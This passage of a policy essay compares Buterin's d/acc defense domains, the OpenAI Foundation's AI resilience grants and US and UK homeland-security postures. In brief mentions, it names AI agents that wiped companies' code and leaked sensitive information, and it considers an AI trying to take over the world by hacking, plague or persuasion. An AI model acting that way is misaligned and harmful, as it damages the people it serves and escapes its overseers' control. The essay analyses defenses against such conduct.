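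The theft from the wallet belongs to the cyber domain even if police never identify the thief, because people still agree that the thief is in the wrong. Whether people agree on this affects how a defense can work. A browser can block malicious code without relying on anyone's opinion, but a tool that labels false stories needs a source for what is true, and Buterin doesn't want that source to be a ministry or a single company.

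**Physical defense.** Buterin considers resilient infrastructure more underrated than missile shields. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from blast or radiation. He therefore favors tools that let people live without long supply chains, and in 2025 he added solar panels and batteries to his examples. Another is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war. These tools carry little risk of helping an attacker, but Starlink fits the second condition poorly because one company runs it.

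**Biological defense.** The essays recommend filtering indoor air, monitoring sewage for viruses and developing vaccines that local laboratories can make from public instructions. Buterin wants people around the world to have a vaccine or other protection within a month of a pandemic's start. Balvi, a fund he is involved with, already pays for such projects and requires them to be open source.

The later essay imagines an outbreak in 2042 that dies out. Filtered air has already slowed the disease, and 60 percent of people wear a mask when a pocket device detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. To use plausible but invented figures, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, filtered air halves that number, and the 60 percent who take these precautions don't infect anyone. Each infected person would then infect an average of 0.6 others, so the outbreak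 would shrink.

| Measures in place | New infections per case | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | The outbreak grows |
| Filtered air | 1.5 | It grows more slowly |
| Advice that 60 percent follow | 1.2 | It grows more slowly still |
| Both | 0.6 | It dies out |

Neither measure stops the outbreak on its own. The filters also protect people who ignore every instruction, which matters to Buterin because he wants public health to rely on buildings and equipment instead of compulsion.

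**Cyber defense.** Phones now contain a separate security chip that can stay safe when an intruder controls the rest of the phone. Web browsers run programs in a sandbox, where they can't read the user's other files. Buterin also promotes zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement mathematically without revealing anything else. For example, a person can prove that they are a citizen of a country and haven't already registered, without revealing which citizen they are. The method suits d/acc because it keeps out fake accounts without a central list of names. It also fits Buterin's background in cryptography, and his Ethereum community uses these proofs heavily.

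**Information defense.** On X (formerly Twitter), users can attach corrections to misleading posts through Community Notes. Its algorithm favors notes that people from across the political spectrum approve of, so a note that only one side supports doesn't appear, however popular it is. Buterin also likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price gives a rough probability.

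Buterin places scam warnings between cyber and information defense, because it is less obvious that an investment is a fraud than that a break-in is a crime. He also admits to stretching the word "defense" for tools such as pol.is, which helps groups find points of agreement when nobody is attacking them.

A hacker who causes a blackout attacks computers but does physical damage, so defenses against the blackout could be classed as cyber or physical. If defenses are sorted by what they protect, the power company's login checks are cyber defense because they protect computers, while a hospital's generator is physical defense whatever caused the blackout. In the 2025 essay, however, Buterin sorts defenses by the attacker's route. Cyber defense would counter an AI that tried to take over the world by hacking computers, biological defense would counter one that used a plague, and information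 defense would counter one that tried to persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other. Physical defense counters none of these three routes, but it would presumably matter most for surviving them.

### Why harden targets when police could chase attackers?

Nearly all the defenses in the four domains deliberately make targets harder to attack. Buterin argues that a more secure internet reduces the need to invade people's privacy or make shady diplomatic deals to go after each hacker. Likewise, he argues, people who can block unwelcome posts have less reason to fight over censorship, and a country that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to go after people for spreading a disease. He also thinks someone could release an artificial virus without anyone being able to tell who made it, so going after the attacker may not even be possible in biology.

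His other reason comes from an experiment with grants at Gitcoin, a funding program in the Ethereum community that used a formula giving extra weight to projects with many supporters. In one round, some of the largest grants went to Twitter personalities whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin pointed out that people could vote for a project but not against it. For the next round he proposed letting them pay to reduce a project's funding, but many people hated the idea.

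Buterin concluded that groups without a leader are fairly good at rewarding what they like, but their attempts to punish can resemble mob justice. Even democratic organizations therefore often leave punishment to a small central board, which is the concentration of power he wants to avoid. A lock avoids this dilemma because using it doesn't require deciding who is guilty. If a bank wrongly suspects a customer of fraud, the customer can lose access to their money, whereas the only loss from an unnecessarily strong lock is what the bank paid for it.

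One unpopular voting rule is weak evidence about human nature, and courts routinely punish people without becoming mobs. The argument is stronger for attackers beyond the reach of courts, such as hackers in a hostile country. Buterin also concedes that hardening has limits, because no one wants to live in a world where everybody wears body armor.

By contrast, The Course Correct's blog essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that people who worry about catastrophic risks spend too much effort on defensive technology and too little on institutions that build alliances, investigate dangers and neutralize them. A state that relied on defense alone would have to watch its adversaries arm themselves indefinitely and hope that its defenses kept up.

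The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because hardening makes pursuit more manageable, though it doesn't remove the need for it. If good locks stop most burglaries, the police have fewer to investigate and can concentrate on the burglars who get through.

### Can a technology be defensive in itself?

D/acc depends on being able to tell which technologies favor defense, but many can help both attackers and defenders. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of AI that finds flaws.

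Buterin replies that every useful political idea has blurred edges. People argue over whether high taxes reduce freedom by taking money or increase it by protecting the poor from misfortune, yet few conclude that freedom means nothing. He says that nuclear weapons clearly favor attack, that nuclear power favors neither side, and that a technology may play different roles over different periods. He thinks people should respond to hard cases by thinking more carefully about the distinction between offensive and defensive technology instead of dropping it.

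This is a fair reply if only a few technologies are ambiguous. The Course Correct raises a more fundamental objection, that the balance between offense and defense depends on the conflict, so the same technology can help the defender in one conflict and the attacker in another. The essay measures the balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, and illustrates it with three invented countries.

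Suppose Countryland would have to spend three times as much to seize half of Nationplace as Nationplace would spend to prevent it. The ratio of attacker to defender spending is then 3, which favors defense. If Countryland wants the whole territory, Nationplace's small population has to spread out more, and the ratio may fall to 1 even though neither side's weapons have changed.

Either country might also strike first, so the reverse attack matters too. Suppose Nationplace can attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would need for its defense. Multiplying the two ratios gives

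3 × 1/6 = 1/2

A product below 1 means that attacking is the better option for both countries. If Countryland then fortifies its border until the second ratio rises from 1/6 to 1, the product becomes 3 and both countries have reason not to attack. So far, defensive acceleration works as its supporters hope.

But the third country, Stateground, has contagious biological weapons that it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. Countryland's new walls remove that fear, so although they make Countryland safer from one neighbor, they make it less safe from Stateground.

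The same reasoning could apply to Buterin's air filters. A country with filters in all its buildings would be safer from its own viruses as well as an enemy's, so it might be readier to release one on a neighbor without filters. The second condition of d/acc helps here, because if filters are cheap and their designs are public, the neighbor can have them too and the first country gains no such advantage. The Course Correct also accepts that the roles of attacker and defender are sometimes fixed, as when society defends itself against a lone bioterrorist.

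When a tool helps both attackers and defenders, deciding who gets it first may do more good than classifying it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three approaches to giving defenders better access to AI for cybersecurity: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. Under all three, it matters who counts as a defender, and the stricter ones give someone the power to decide. A company that gives access only to approved security teams may well shift the balance in their favor, but it fails Buterin's second condition.

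Ideally, a defensive technology would work only while someone is using it to defend, and *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether people could build one. Installing a software patch can only close a hole, but publishing the patch can help attackers, as Lee's Firefox experiments showed.

### If there is no time to build defenses

Buterin found another objection more compelling. Air filters, secure software and better ways of settling arguments would take decades to build and spread. Some AI safety researchers expected AI to match humans within about three years and to become superintelligent (far more capable than any human) about three years later. If they are right, accelerating good technologies isn't enough, and governments also have to slow down dangerous ones.

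In 2023, Buterin offered little beyond a general plea not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In his 2025 essay, he considers what regulation he would support if the danger were high and superintelligence possibly five years away. He remains wary of regulation, partly because rules tend to fit the technology of the day. SB-1047, a California bill, covered models costing more than $100 million to train, but soon afterward the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He is also wary because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

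Buterin's first proposal is to make people legally liable for damage they cause with AI. He would put liability mainly on users because they decide what the AI does. That would encourage companies to build tools that follow their users' intentions closely, since customers who have to pay for an AI's mistakes won't want one that acts on its own. But a user may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that build AI or offer it as a service.

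He then makes the more unusual suggestion that owners of equipment should be liable if an AI takes it over while doing catastrophic harm. If an AI hacked a biology laboratory and used its machines to make a virus, the laboratory would be liable too. This gives the laboratory a reason to protect everyone else, though it sounds harsh on a victim of hacking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laboratory has a 1 percent chance per year of being taken over, and that a $1 million security upgrade would halve this chance. A takeover would cost the laboratory itself $20 million and the public $500 million. Without liability, the upgrade saves the laboratory an average of

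0.5% × $20 million = $100,000 a year

and its managers turn it down. With liability, the upgrade saves an average of $2.6 million a year, and they buy it. A law that punishes careless owners thus leads to hardening, without anyone having to identify the attacker.

The calculation fails if the laboratory has only $30 million in assets, because it can't lose more than that. Buterin raises this problem for users, and it also applies to owners. Compulsory insurance might help, but only when the damage is moderate.

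If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three digital signatures every week, each from a different major international body, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures wouldn't name any particular machine, so the bodies could authorize only all machines or none.

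Buterin gives several reasons for this design. The system would barely affect developers until an emergency. It would not affect home computers, which is why he aims for 90 to 99 percent instead of 100. No government could quietly exempt its army if the army used the same hardware. Everyone would stop on equal terms, whereas export controls hold back one country while another continues.

The chief benefit would be time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) offers a way to express this mathematically: a harmful technology becomes safe at a rate λ, which may fall as people use the technology on a larger scale. If the rate stays constant, the chance that a solution arrives within *t* years is

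1 − e^(−λt)

If a solution would take five years on average, λ is 0.2, and a two-year pause gives a 33 percent chance of finding one in time. If people worked five times as fast during the pause, the chance would be 86 percent. Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, which would make success nearly certain. But his pause would also switch off most of the AI that researchers and security teams might use, so it could reduce λ.

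The switch is also in some tension with Buterin's distrust of central power. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could shut it down by refusing to sign. Buterin limits the danger by giving the bodies no way to favor a friend or punish an enemy, but they could still make a mistake or threaten a shutdown to get something else.

Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps. Whatever a supercomputer can do today, he expects a laptop to do about five years later, and laptops would have no switch. The lasting protection would have to come from the four domains. (He returned to the question of whether such defenses could hold in July 2025, in response to a scenario of AI takeover.)

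### A measure without a domain

Liability for hacked equipment fits Buterin's scheme because it leads owners to harden what they own. A laboratory's improvements count as biological or cyber defense, depending on what they protect. The hardware pause does not fit any of the scheme's categories.

A pause that works by switching off chips doesn't fit any of the four categories of defense. Chips are physical, but switching them off doesn't make a power line or a food supply harder to damage, so the pause isn't physical defense. It isn't biological defense either, because it doesn't help anyone resist a virus. Cyber defense seems closest, since the switch relies on a secure chip and digital signatures. But cyber defense keeps a computer working for its owner despite an attacker, while the pause stops the computer whether or not anyone has attacked it. Nor is the pause information defense, because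 it doesn't help people judge what is true.

The domains sort defenses by what they protect, but the pause protects everything at once by limiting the supply of computing power to AI. If governments used it to delay the development of more capable systems, Bernardi and colleagues would call it a capability-modifying intervention and place it outside adaptation.

Buterin also thinks that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide a fast-moving fight between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it. Used that way, the pause would be interdiction, because it would take away a particular attacker's means. But it would be extremely blunt, because it would also take computing power away from everyone else.

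The four domains can still be combined with the three kinds of adaptation: avoidance before a harmful use, defense between the use and the first harm, and remedy afterward. The table below names an initial harm for each domain. Most of the examples come from Buterin's essays, but the two involving prosecution and the election inquiry do not.

| Domain | Initial harm | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
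| Physical | Homes lose power after an attack on the grid | Countries agree to prosecute saboteurs | Home batteries take over when the supply fails | Satellite internet keeps people in contact during the blackout |
| Biological | The first person catches an artificial virus | Governments prosecute people who prepare biological attacks | Air filters remove the virus before anyone inhales it | Local laboratories make a vaccine to limit the outbreak |
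| Cyber | A thief gets the key to someone's online wallet | Security chips make theft so difficult that thieves don't try | A browser's sandbox keeps malicious code away from the key | Contacts whom the owner chose in advance help to replace the key |
| Information | Voters believe a false story about a candidate | Zero-knowledge proofs keep one person from opening thousands of accounts to spread it | Community Notes corrects the story before readers accept it | An impartial inquiry establishes what happened |

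## The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience program

The OpenAI Foundation, the largest charity in the United States, has begun choosing which measures like those in this table to fund. It controls the company OpenAI and owned about 26 percent of it in October 2025. Its stake, including rights to more shares, was worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

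### From a $25 billion promise to the first grants

The Foundation has committed $25 billion to two programs. One pays for research on diseases, and the other is for "AI resilience", which AJC's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* (2025) explained as ways to minimize the risks of AI. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), board chair Bret Taylor expected the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across all its programs.

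Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience program. Around the start of June, he announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, about half a percent of the $25 billion. Neither Taylor nor Zaremba says how the two programs will divide the full $25 billion. The other program had announced $100 million in grants in April, and in September Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than another $125 million in *Public Data for Health*.

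By December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The promise is about 25 times the amount approved in those months. A comparison with government spending therefore depends on whether it uses the amount promised, approved or paid.

### Two domains, the models and a population

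Zaremba chose four areas where he sees large near-term risks and a chance of immediate impact. This is a reasonable way to pick grants, but the areas don't divide the field by a single criterion.

| Area | What the Foundation plans to support | When it acts (2024 framework) | What it protects (d/acc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-resilience | Barriers to making pathogens, early detection of outbreaks, air cleaning, medicines | Avoidance, defense and remedy | Biological |
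| Cyber-resilience | Security for important organizations with little money | Mostly defense | Cyber |
| AI model safety | Independent testing, ways to verify safe deployment, alignment research | Mostly outside adaptation | No domain |
| AI's impact on young people | Independent research to guide families, schools and policymakers | Depends on how people use the findings | No domain |

Cyber-resilience is the easiest part of the program to classify. Zaremba reasons that large companies can afford to protect themselves with AI, so the Foundation should help organizations that can't. This makes sense if attackers look for the weakest target, because extra security at a bank may only divert them to a poorly funded hospital.

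AI model safety concerns the AI systems themselves, so most of it falls outside adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it. The exception is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Independent testing could lead to adaptation or to other kinds of intervention. If a test shows that a model can help design a virus, its developer might hold the model back, which is a capability-modifying intervention. A health ministry might buy masks in response, which is adaptation.

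Young people are a population who need protection in every domain, so a grant to secure a school's computers could count under both cyber-resilience and young people. The Foundation is starting with research, which belongs to the first step of the adaptation cycle. If the research found that long conversations with chatbots at night were harming teenagers, a school could teach pupils to avoid them (avoidance), a doctor could treat those already affected (remedy), and a company could refuse accounts to children, which would change who has access to the capability.

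Two of the four d/acc domains, information defense and physical defense, have no area of their own in Zaremba's list. For example, a tool that detects faked recordings of politicians has no obvious place there, and neither does a home battery. Zaremba plans to add areas, so these gaps may close. In March, Taylor had listed only three areas, which did not include cybersecurity. The Foundation also considers AI's effects on the economy part of resilience but has given them a separate program because the problem is so large.

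These choices affect any spending total. Zaremba gives no breakdown by area, but if each area got a quarter of the $130 million, counting only the two domains would put adaptation spending at $65 million. Including the work on young people would raise the total to $97.5 million, and adding model safety would bring it to the full $130 million. A government that wanted to track spending on adaptation to AI, as the OECD does for climate, could therefore double its figure just by changing what it counts.

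### Prevention, detection and defense against pandemics

Zaremba divides bio-resilience into prevention, detection and defense. He gives priority to "pathogen-agnostic" measures, which work even if no one knows in advance which pathogen to expect. This matters for engineered viruses because an attacker can design one that defenders have not anticipated.

**Prevention** means making it harder for attackers to get the expertise, equipment and materials they need. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences. This is avoidance in the 2024 framework, since it acts before anyone releases a pathogen. Restrictions on expertise are harder to classify. A university can check who takes a laboratory course, but an AI model can also provide expertise, and training the model to refuse dangerous questions is not adaptation. Prevention therefore includes both measures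 that Bernardi and colleagues count as adaptation and measures that they don't.

One of the program's publicly known grants funds **detection**. In August 2026, SecureBio, which works on biological threats, announced a $17.2 million grant from the Foundation in *Building a three day early warning*. SecureBio collects sewage and nasal swabs and reads the genetic material in them. Its method, metagenomic sequencing, picks up a wide range of genetic material, whereas older tests look for particular known viruses. Software then flags anything suspicious, including signs of engineering.

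SecureBio needs 14 days to turn a sample into an actionable result, and plans to cut this to three within a year. Most of the improvement should come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and better data processing. The grant also pays for swabs in three more cities and for sequencing more genetic material each week. The laboratory can already handle more than 80 samples a week but has been running well below that because supplies are expensive.

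To see what 11 days are worth, suppose that 1,000 people are infected when SecureBio collects the sample, and that infections double every *d* days. After *t* days the number of infections is

1,000 × 2^(t/d)

| Infections double every | Infections after 3 days | Infections after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2,000 | about 25,400 |
| 7 days | about 1,350 | 4,000 |

An early result helps more when the disease spreads faster, but the time saved is wasted if officials spend it arguing. Testing saves no time if the sample contains too little virus to detect. SecureBio says detection is worthwhile only when it is fast enough to trigger an effective response.

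If the initial harm is the first infection, this kind of detection is part of a remedy, because people have to be infected before their sewage contains the virus. But for a town the virus hasn't reached, the same warning is a defense.

**Defense**, the last heading, includes protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. Under the 2024 framework, air filters are also a defense, but a drug for someone who is already ill is a remedy. The Foundation classifies both as defense. In March, Taylor used the word "mitigation" for what Zaremba now calls "defense".

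Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, divide the same measures differently, into four layers: delay, detect, withstand and combat. "Delay" seems more accurate than "prevention" if determined attackers will eventually get what they need. Scharfman and Strahle also argue that AI will help attackers faster than defenders, because better AI assistance can spread as software while much of the defense is physical infrastructure. If so, the Foundation can't rely on AI to make its biological defenses cheap and will have to spend much of its money on equipment.

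### Paying the people who test OpenAI's models

SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks, so a grant from OpenAI's parent charity creates a conflict of interest. SecureBio can spend the money only on detection, and the team that tests models has its own leadership and budget. The grant does not limit what anyone at SecureBio can publish.

These arrangements guard against direct pressure but do less about the temptation to stay on good terms with a rich funder. That temptation could be stronger in the model-safety area, where the Foundation plans to support independent evaluators directly. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI. If an evaluator's findings delayed an important OpenAI model, the Foundation's $167 billion stake could fall by 1 percent, a loss of $1.67 billion, which is more than all the grants it approved in those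 eight months.

Defenses in general raise a similar worry. If air filters and early warnings make a pandemic less likely, AI companies may feel less need for strong safeguards on their models. Accepting weaker safeguards in return for these defenses would be a bad trade at present, since SecureBio says it has far less money than protecting a whole country would take.

### How far the label has spread

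OpenAI, the company, uses the same vocabulary. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* calls "AI resilience" essential, alongside democratization and the gradual release of new systems. In May 2026, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a biodefense product that gives approved developers and US government partners access to an AI model called GPT-Rosalind. One of the announcement's headings describes the product as "defensive acceleration".

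Rosalind Biodefense may well help defenders, but it meets only half of Buterin's definition, because one company, OpenAI, decides who counts as a defender. The same is true of the $1 billion that OpenAI promised in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* in September to protect essential services. Part of that sum is subsidized access to OpenAI's cybersecurity products, so it isn't directly comparable with the Foundation's grants.

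"Resilience" already had two meanings in this field, and Zaremba adds a third, broader one. He defines AI resilience as "the ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI", which could include almost anything that makes AI safer. The Foundation's job advertisement, *Open roles*, describes the program's work as "biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, and more". The Foundation also seeks someone to explore buying or renting computing power, which could support any of these areas. Such a broad label lets a funder respond quickly to new problems, but it is little use for finding gaps because it gives no clear way to tell what is missing.

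### Startups and national strategy

Entrepreneur First's def/acc program for founders, named after Buterin's idea, funds defenses by investing in new companies. The SecureBio grant alone equals 68 of the program's $250,000 investments.

Investors need companies that can find customers. A landlord might buy air filters, and a bank might buy fraud-detection software. A warning about a new virus is harder to sell because everyone benefits from it, whether or not they paid. Startups therefore seem a good source of protective products that individual customers will buy, while public goods such as outbreak detection need grants or taxes.

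Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), written for RAND, makes the case for resilience to people who mainly want their country to win. Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". It holds that some accidents are inevitable in a complex system whose parts depend closely on each other, however good the safety devices are, because small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common because they act quickly inside systems that are already complex. He cites agents that have wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information.

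If so, a country should care about the benefit of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it afterward to a marathon, in which accidents weigh the runners down. A country that develops advanced AI later than its rivals could still benefit more from it if it has fewer accidents.

Invented numbers show how. Suppose AI brings each of two countries $100 billion a year. The first country starts two years earlier but loses $60 billion a year to accidents, while the second loses only $40 billion. After *t* years, their total net benefits in billions are

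first country: 40 × t

second country: 60 × (t − 2)

The totals are equal after six years, at $240 billion, and the second country is ahead from then on. But this depends on the early start bringing no lasting advantage. If the first country used its two-year head start to raise its yearly benefit to $120 billion, both countries would gain a net $60 billion a year and the second would never catch up. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest if accidents are expensive and early leads are temporary. It also doesn't cover extreme cases, such as human extinction, that would end the competition altogether.

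Jackson sees useful work for individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and each level of government. Dividing the work by who does it makes it easier to assign responsibility, which neither the 2024 framework nor d/acc does directly.

### Does anyone pay for interdiction?

Zaremba's essay does not mention interdiction, but two of its proposals come close. The first is refusing to sell DNA to suspicious customers. This denies an attacker the means, but the same check applies to every customer, so it is closer to a general barrier than to action against a particular attacker. It would lead to interdiction if the company also reported the customer and the police acted. The second is using AI to speed up the response to cyberattacks, which might include removing an intruder from a victim's network, though Zaremba doesn't say so.

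Zaremba's main historical example, how cities learned to live with fire, has the same gap. He describes fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes, which protect against both accidental fires and arson. He doesn't mention that cities also investigate arson and imprison arsonists.

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity and can't arrest anyone or seize a server, so its silence on interdiction is understandable. It could still fund work needed for interdiction, such as better ways to trace an engineered virus to the laboratory that made it. Entrepreneur First's terms would suit both a startup that traces hackers and one that makes air filters, but the hacker-tracing startup would need the police to act on its findings.

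In his key takeaways, Jackson recommends managing risks and being able to withstand and recover from disruption. He does not mention pursuing attackers there, which fits his emphasis on accidents, since these often have no attacker. He does draw on civil defense and on preparations for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. His paper uses the name SeeSay4AI for an AI version of the "See Something, Say Something" campaign, which asks the public to report suspicious behavior. Such a report could lead the police to a criminal or an engineer to a faulty agent, provided someone has the authority to step in.

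## Homeland-security postures in the United States and the United Kingdom

Governments plan the work of police and security agencies by posture, a general stance toward a threat, such as preventing it or recovering from it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Preparedness*, President Obama ordered a US National Preparedness System in a directive called PPD-8, and the job passed to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The British government set up CONTEST, its counterterrorism strategy, in 2003, and the Home Office's *CONTEST 2023 Factsheet* (2023) describes the 2023 version as the fourth.

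### Five American mission areas

The US government sets out its postures, which it calls mission areas, in the *National Preparedness Goal* (2015). It divides them into 32 "core capabilities", such as firefighting and cybersecurity.

| Mission area | Purpose | Example of a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stop a threatened or actual act of terrorism | Tracing an attack to its source |
| Protection | Secure the country against terrorism and disasters | Cybersecurity |
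| Mitigation | Lessen the impact of disasters | Reducing long-term vulnerability |
| Response | Save lives and meet basic needs after an incident | Firefighting |
| Recovery | Help communities get back on their feet | Restoring housing |

"Prevention" is much narrower here than in ordinary English and covers only imminent terrorist threats, while the other four areas cover every kind of hazard, from hurricanes to cyberattacks. An imminent threat is an attack that officials have specific and credible warning of, one already in progress, or a second attack that may follow the first. A vaccination campaign is therefore not prevention, and neither is most work against cybercrime, because a gang that holds a hospital's files for ransom usually wants money and has no political aim.

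The current text is the second edition, from September 2015. *National Preparedness Goal Whats New 2015* (FEMA, 2015) lists a stronger emphasis on imminent terrorist threats among the changes. In March 2025 FEMA made what it called minor administrative updates to comply with executive orders, but kept the edition and its date. A larger change may come from the FEMA Review Council. It recommended that state, local, tribal and territorial governments take the lead in handling disasters while FEMA concentrates on standards, coordination and catastrophes, according to KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026). FEMA (2026) invited comments on the council's report until June 8. The recommendation is about who should do the work, so it wouldn't by itself change the five categories.

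### Interdiction as an official capability

One of the 32 capabilities, "Interdiction and Disruption", is officially defined as "Delay, divert, intercept, halt, apprehend, or secure threats and/or hazards." This definition is slightly broader than the one given earlier for interdiction because it includes hazards, which may not involve an attacker.

The capability belongs to both prevention and protection, but its targets differ. Under prevention, officers stop people, vehicles and cargo connected with an imminent terrorist attack. They also make bombs safe and block terrorists' access to money and dangerous materials. Protection also covers ordinary crime, at home and across borders, and the threat doesn't have to be imminent. Action against a criminal who uses AI would therefore normally come under protection.

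The planners had physical threats in mind. The prevention targets cover stopping people and cargo by land, air and sea. US military doctrine from the same era similarly applies interdiction in support of law enforcement to "vessels, vehicles, aircraft, people and cargo", in the passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Interdiction Operations* (2007). Neither list includes computer networks. The *National Preparedness Goal* puts online "operations against malicious actors" under a separate capability, cybersecurity, which belongs only to protection. The government's plans for dealing with a hacker therefore fall under two headings.

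The mission areas overlap, with seven of the 32 capabilities belonging to more than one. Prevention shares all of its capabilities except forensics and attribution, which means working out who carried out or prepared an attack, and how. It makes sense for Prevention to specialize in this, since officers can't stop a particular attacker without knowing who or where the attacker is.

### Four British strands

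CONTEST deals only with terrorism, and it gives action against attackers a whole strand. In the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism strategy (CONTEST) 2023* (2023), the four strands are:

- **Prevent** stops people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism.
- **Pursue** stops terrorist attacks by detecting, investigating and disrupting terrorist activity.
- **Protect** makes the country less vulnerable to an attack.
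- **Prepare** reduces the impact of an attack that happens anyway.

The Home Office explains that Prevent and Pursue reduce the threat, Protect reduces vulnerability and Prepare reduces impact. Threat, vulnerability and impact correspond closely to the three factors in the earlier formula for expected loss: the number of harmful uses, the chance of harm per use and the impact per harm. Civil servants and AI researchers seem to have arrived at much the same division separately, which suggests that it is a natural one. But the British scheme also splits the first factor into changing people's minds (Prevent) and stopping them from acting (Pursue).

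Prevent intervenes early, mostly by persuasion. A teacher who worries about a pupil can refer them to the program. A panel that includes police, schools and health services may then offer support, which the pupil is free to refuse. In the year to March 2022 there were 6,406 referrals, and panels took on 804.

British Prevent and American prevention therefore cover largely different activities. Prevent includes talking to a teenager who has started to admire terrorists. American prevention begins only when an attack is imminent, so it includes stopping a terrorist who is driving toward a target, which Britain classes as Pursue. The OpenAI Foundation uses "prevention" in a third sense, for barriers that keep expertise and materials from people who might make a pathogen. Officials who agree to "spend more on prevention" could mean entirely different budgets.

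### How the postures map onto avoidance, defense and remedy

The table below sorts the nine postures by the 2024 framework's categories. The start of an attack counts as the harmful use, and the first injury or loss of service counts as the initial harm. The examples were chosen to illustrate the official definitions.

| Posture | Avoidance | Defense | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prevention | Police arrest a terrorist the day before an attack | Officers stop an attack in progress | – |
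| US protection | Police break up a criminal gang | Login checks keep an intruder out | Technicians restore damaged computers |
| US mitigation | – | Spare equipment keeps the power on | Local backup supplies shorten a blackout |
| US response | – | A hospital isolates infected computers before patients suffer | Ambulance crews treat the injured |
| US recovery | – | – | A city rebuilds homes |
| UK Prevent | A mentor steers someone away from terrorism | – | – |
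| UK Pursue | Police arrest a plotter | Police stop an attacker on the way to the target | – |
| UK Protect | Visible barriers discourage an attempt | Barriers stop a vehicle before it reaches a crowd | – |
| UK Prepare | – | – | Emergency services practice working together |

Only recovery, Prevent and Prepare each fit neatly in one column. Most mismatches arise because the 2024 framework sorts measures by when they take effect, while the mission areas sort them by purpose. FEMA's training page on the *National Preparedness Goal* describes each mission area as the capabilities needed to achieve a function "at any time (before, during, or after an incident)".

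Protection and mitigation both overlap with defense. Suppose a power company fences a substation and installs a spare transformer. The fence is protection because it keeps attackers out, and the spare is mitigation because it limits what they achieve if they get in. If a saboteur climbs the fence and wrecks a transformer, but the spare takes over before any home loses power, the spare has acted between the attack and the first harm. Under the 2024 framework, both measures are defenses.

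Protection and mitigation also extend beyond defense. The official description of cybersecurity, a protection capability, includes restoring systems after damage, which is a remedy. Reducing long-term vulnerability, a mitigation capability, means making harm less likely, less severe and shorter, so a single program can change two factors in the formula: the chance of harm and its impact.

**Response** can be either a defense or a remedy, because an incident can begin before anyone is harmed. If a hospital finds an intruder in its network and disconnects the infected machines before any patient is harmed, its response is a defense. If it finds the intruder only after patients have been harmed, the same team's work is a remedy. A government adding up its spending on remedies would have to decide how much of that team's salaries to count.

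**Pursuit** has no single counterpart because police can catch an attacker at almost any point. In the invented country from earlier, attacks on hospitals cost an expected $20 million a year, and one police unit might do two kinds of work that reduce this loss. Arresting a gang responsible for half the attacks would cut the expected loss to $10 million by avoidance. If the gang stayed free, disconnecting its servers during attacks often enough to halve the success rate would also cut the loss to $10 million, but by defense.

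AI complicates this further, because a terrorist may use it long before an attack. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2026 that his officers had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). In the 2024 framework, the harmful use is the use of AI, so arresting a suspect who has already used it to study a target is a defense, because the arrest comes between the use and the first harm. Arresting the same suspect before that use is avoidance. A counterterrorism officer would say that both arrests prevent an attack that hasn't begun, and since they could be only an evening apart, the difference would hardly matter to the police.

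### What makes pursuit workable for a state

Security agencies can treat interdiction as a category of defense because they have the legal powers and assigned officers to carry it out, and they can usually identify their adversary.

The legal powers go well beyond arrest. According to CONTEST's account of Pursue, the government restricts terrorist groups' access to money, bans some groups from the country, and is prepared to use lethal force abroad against an imminent threat when it has no other option. These powers can do great harm if officers pick the wrong person, so they come with supervision. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) has chapters on arrests, disruptive powers, litigation safeguards and oversight.

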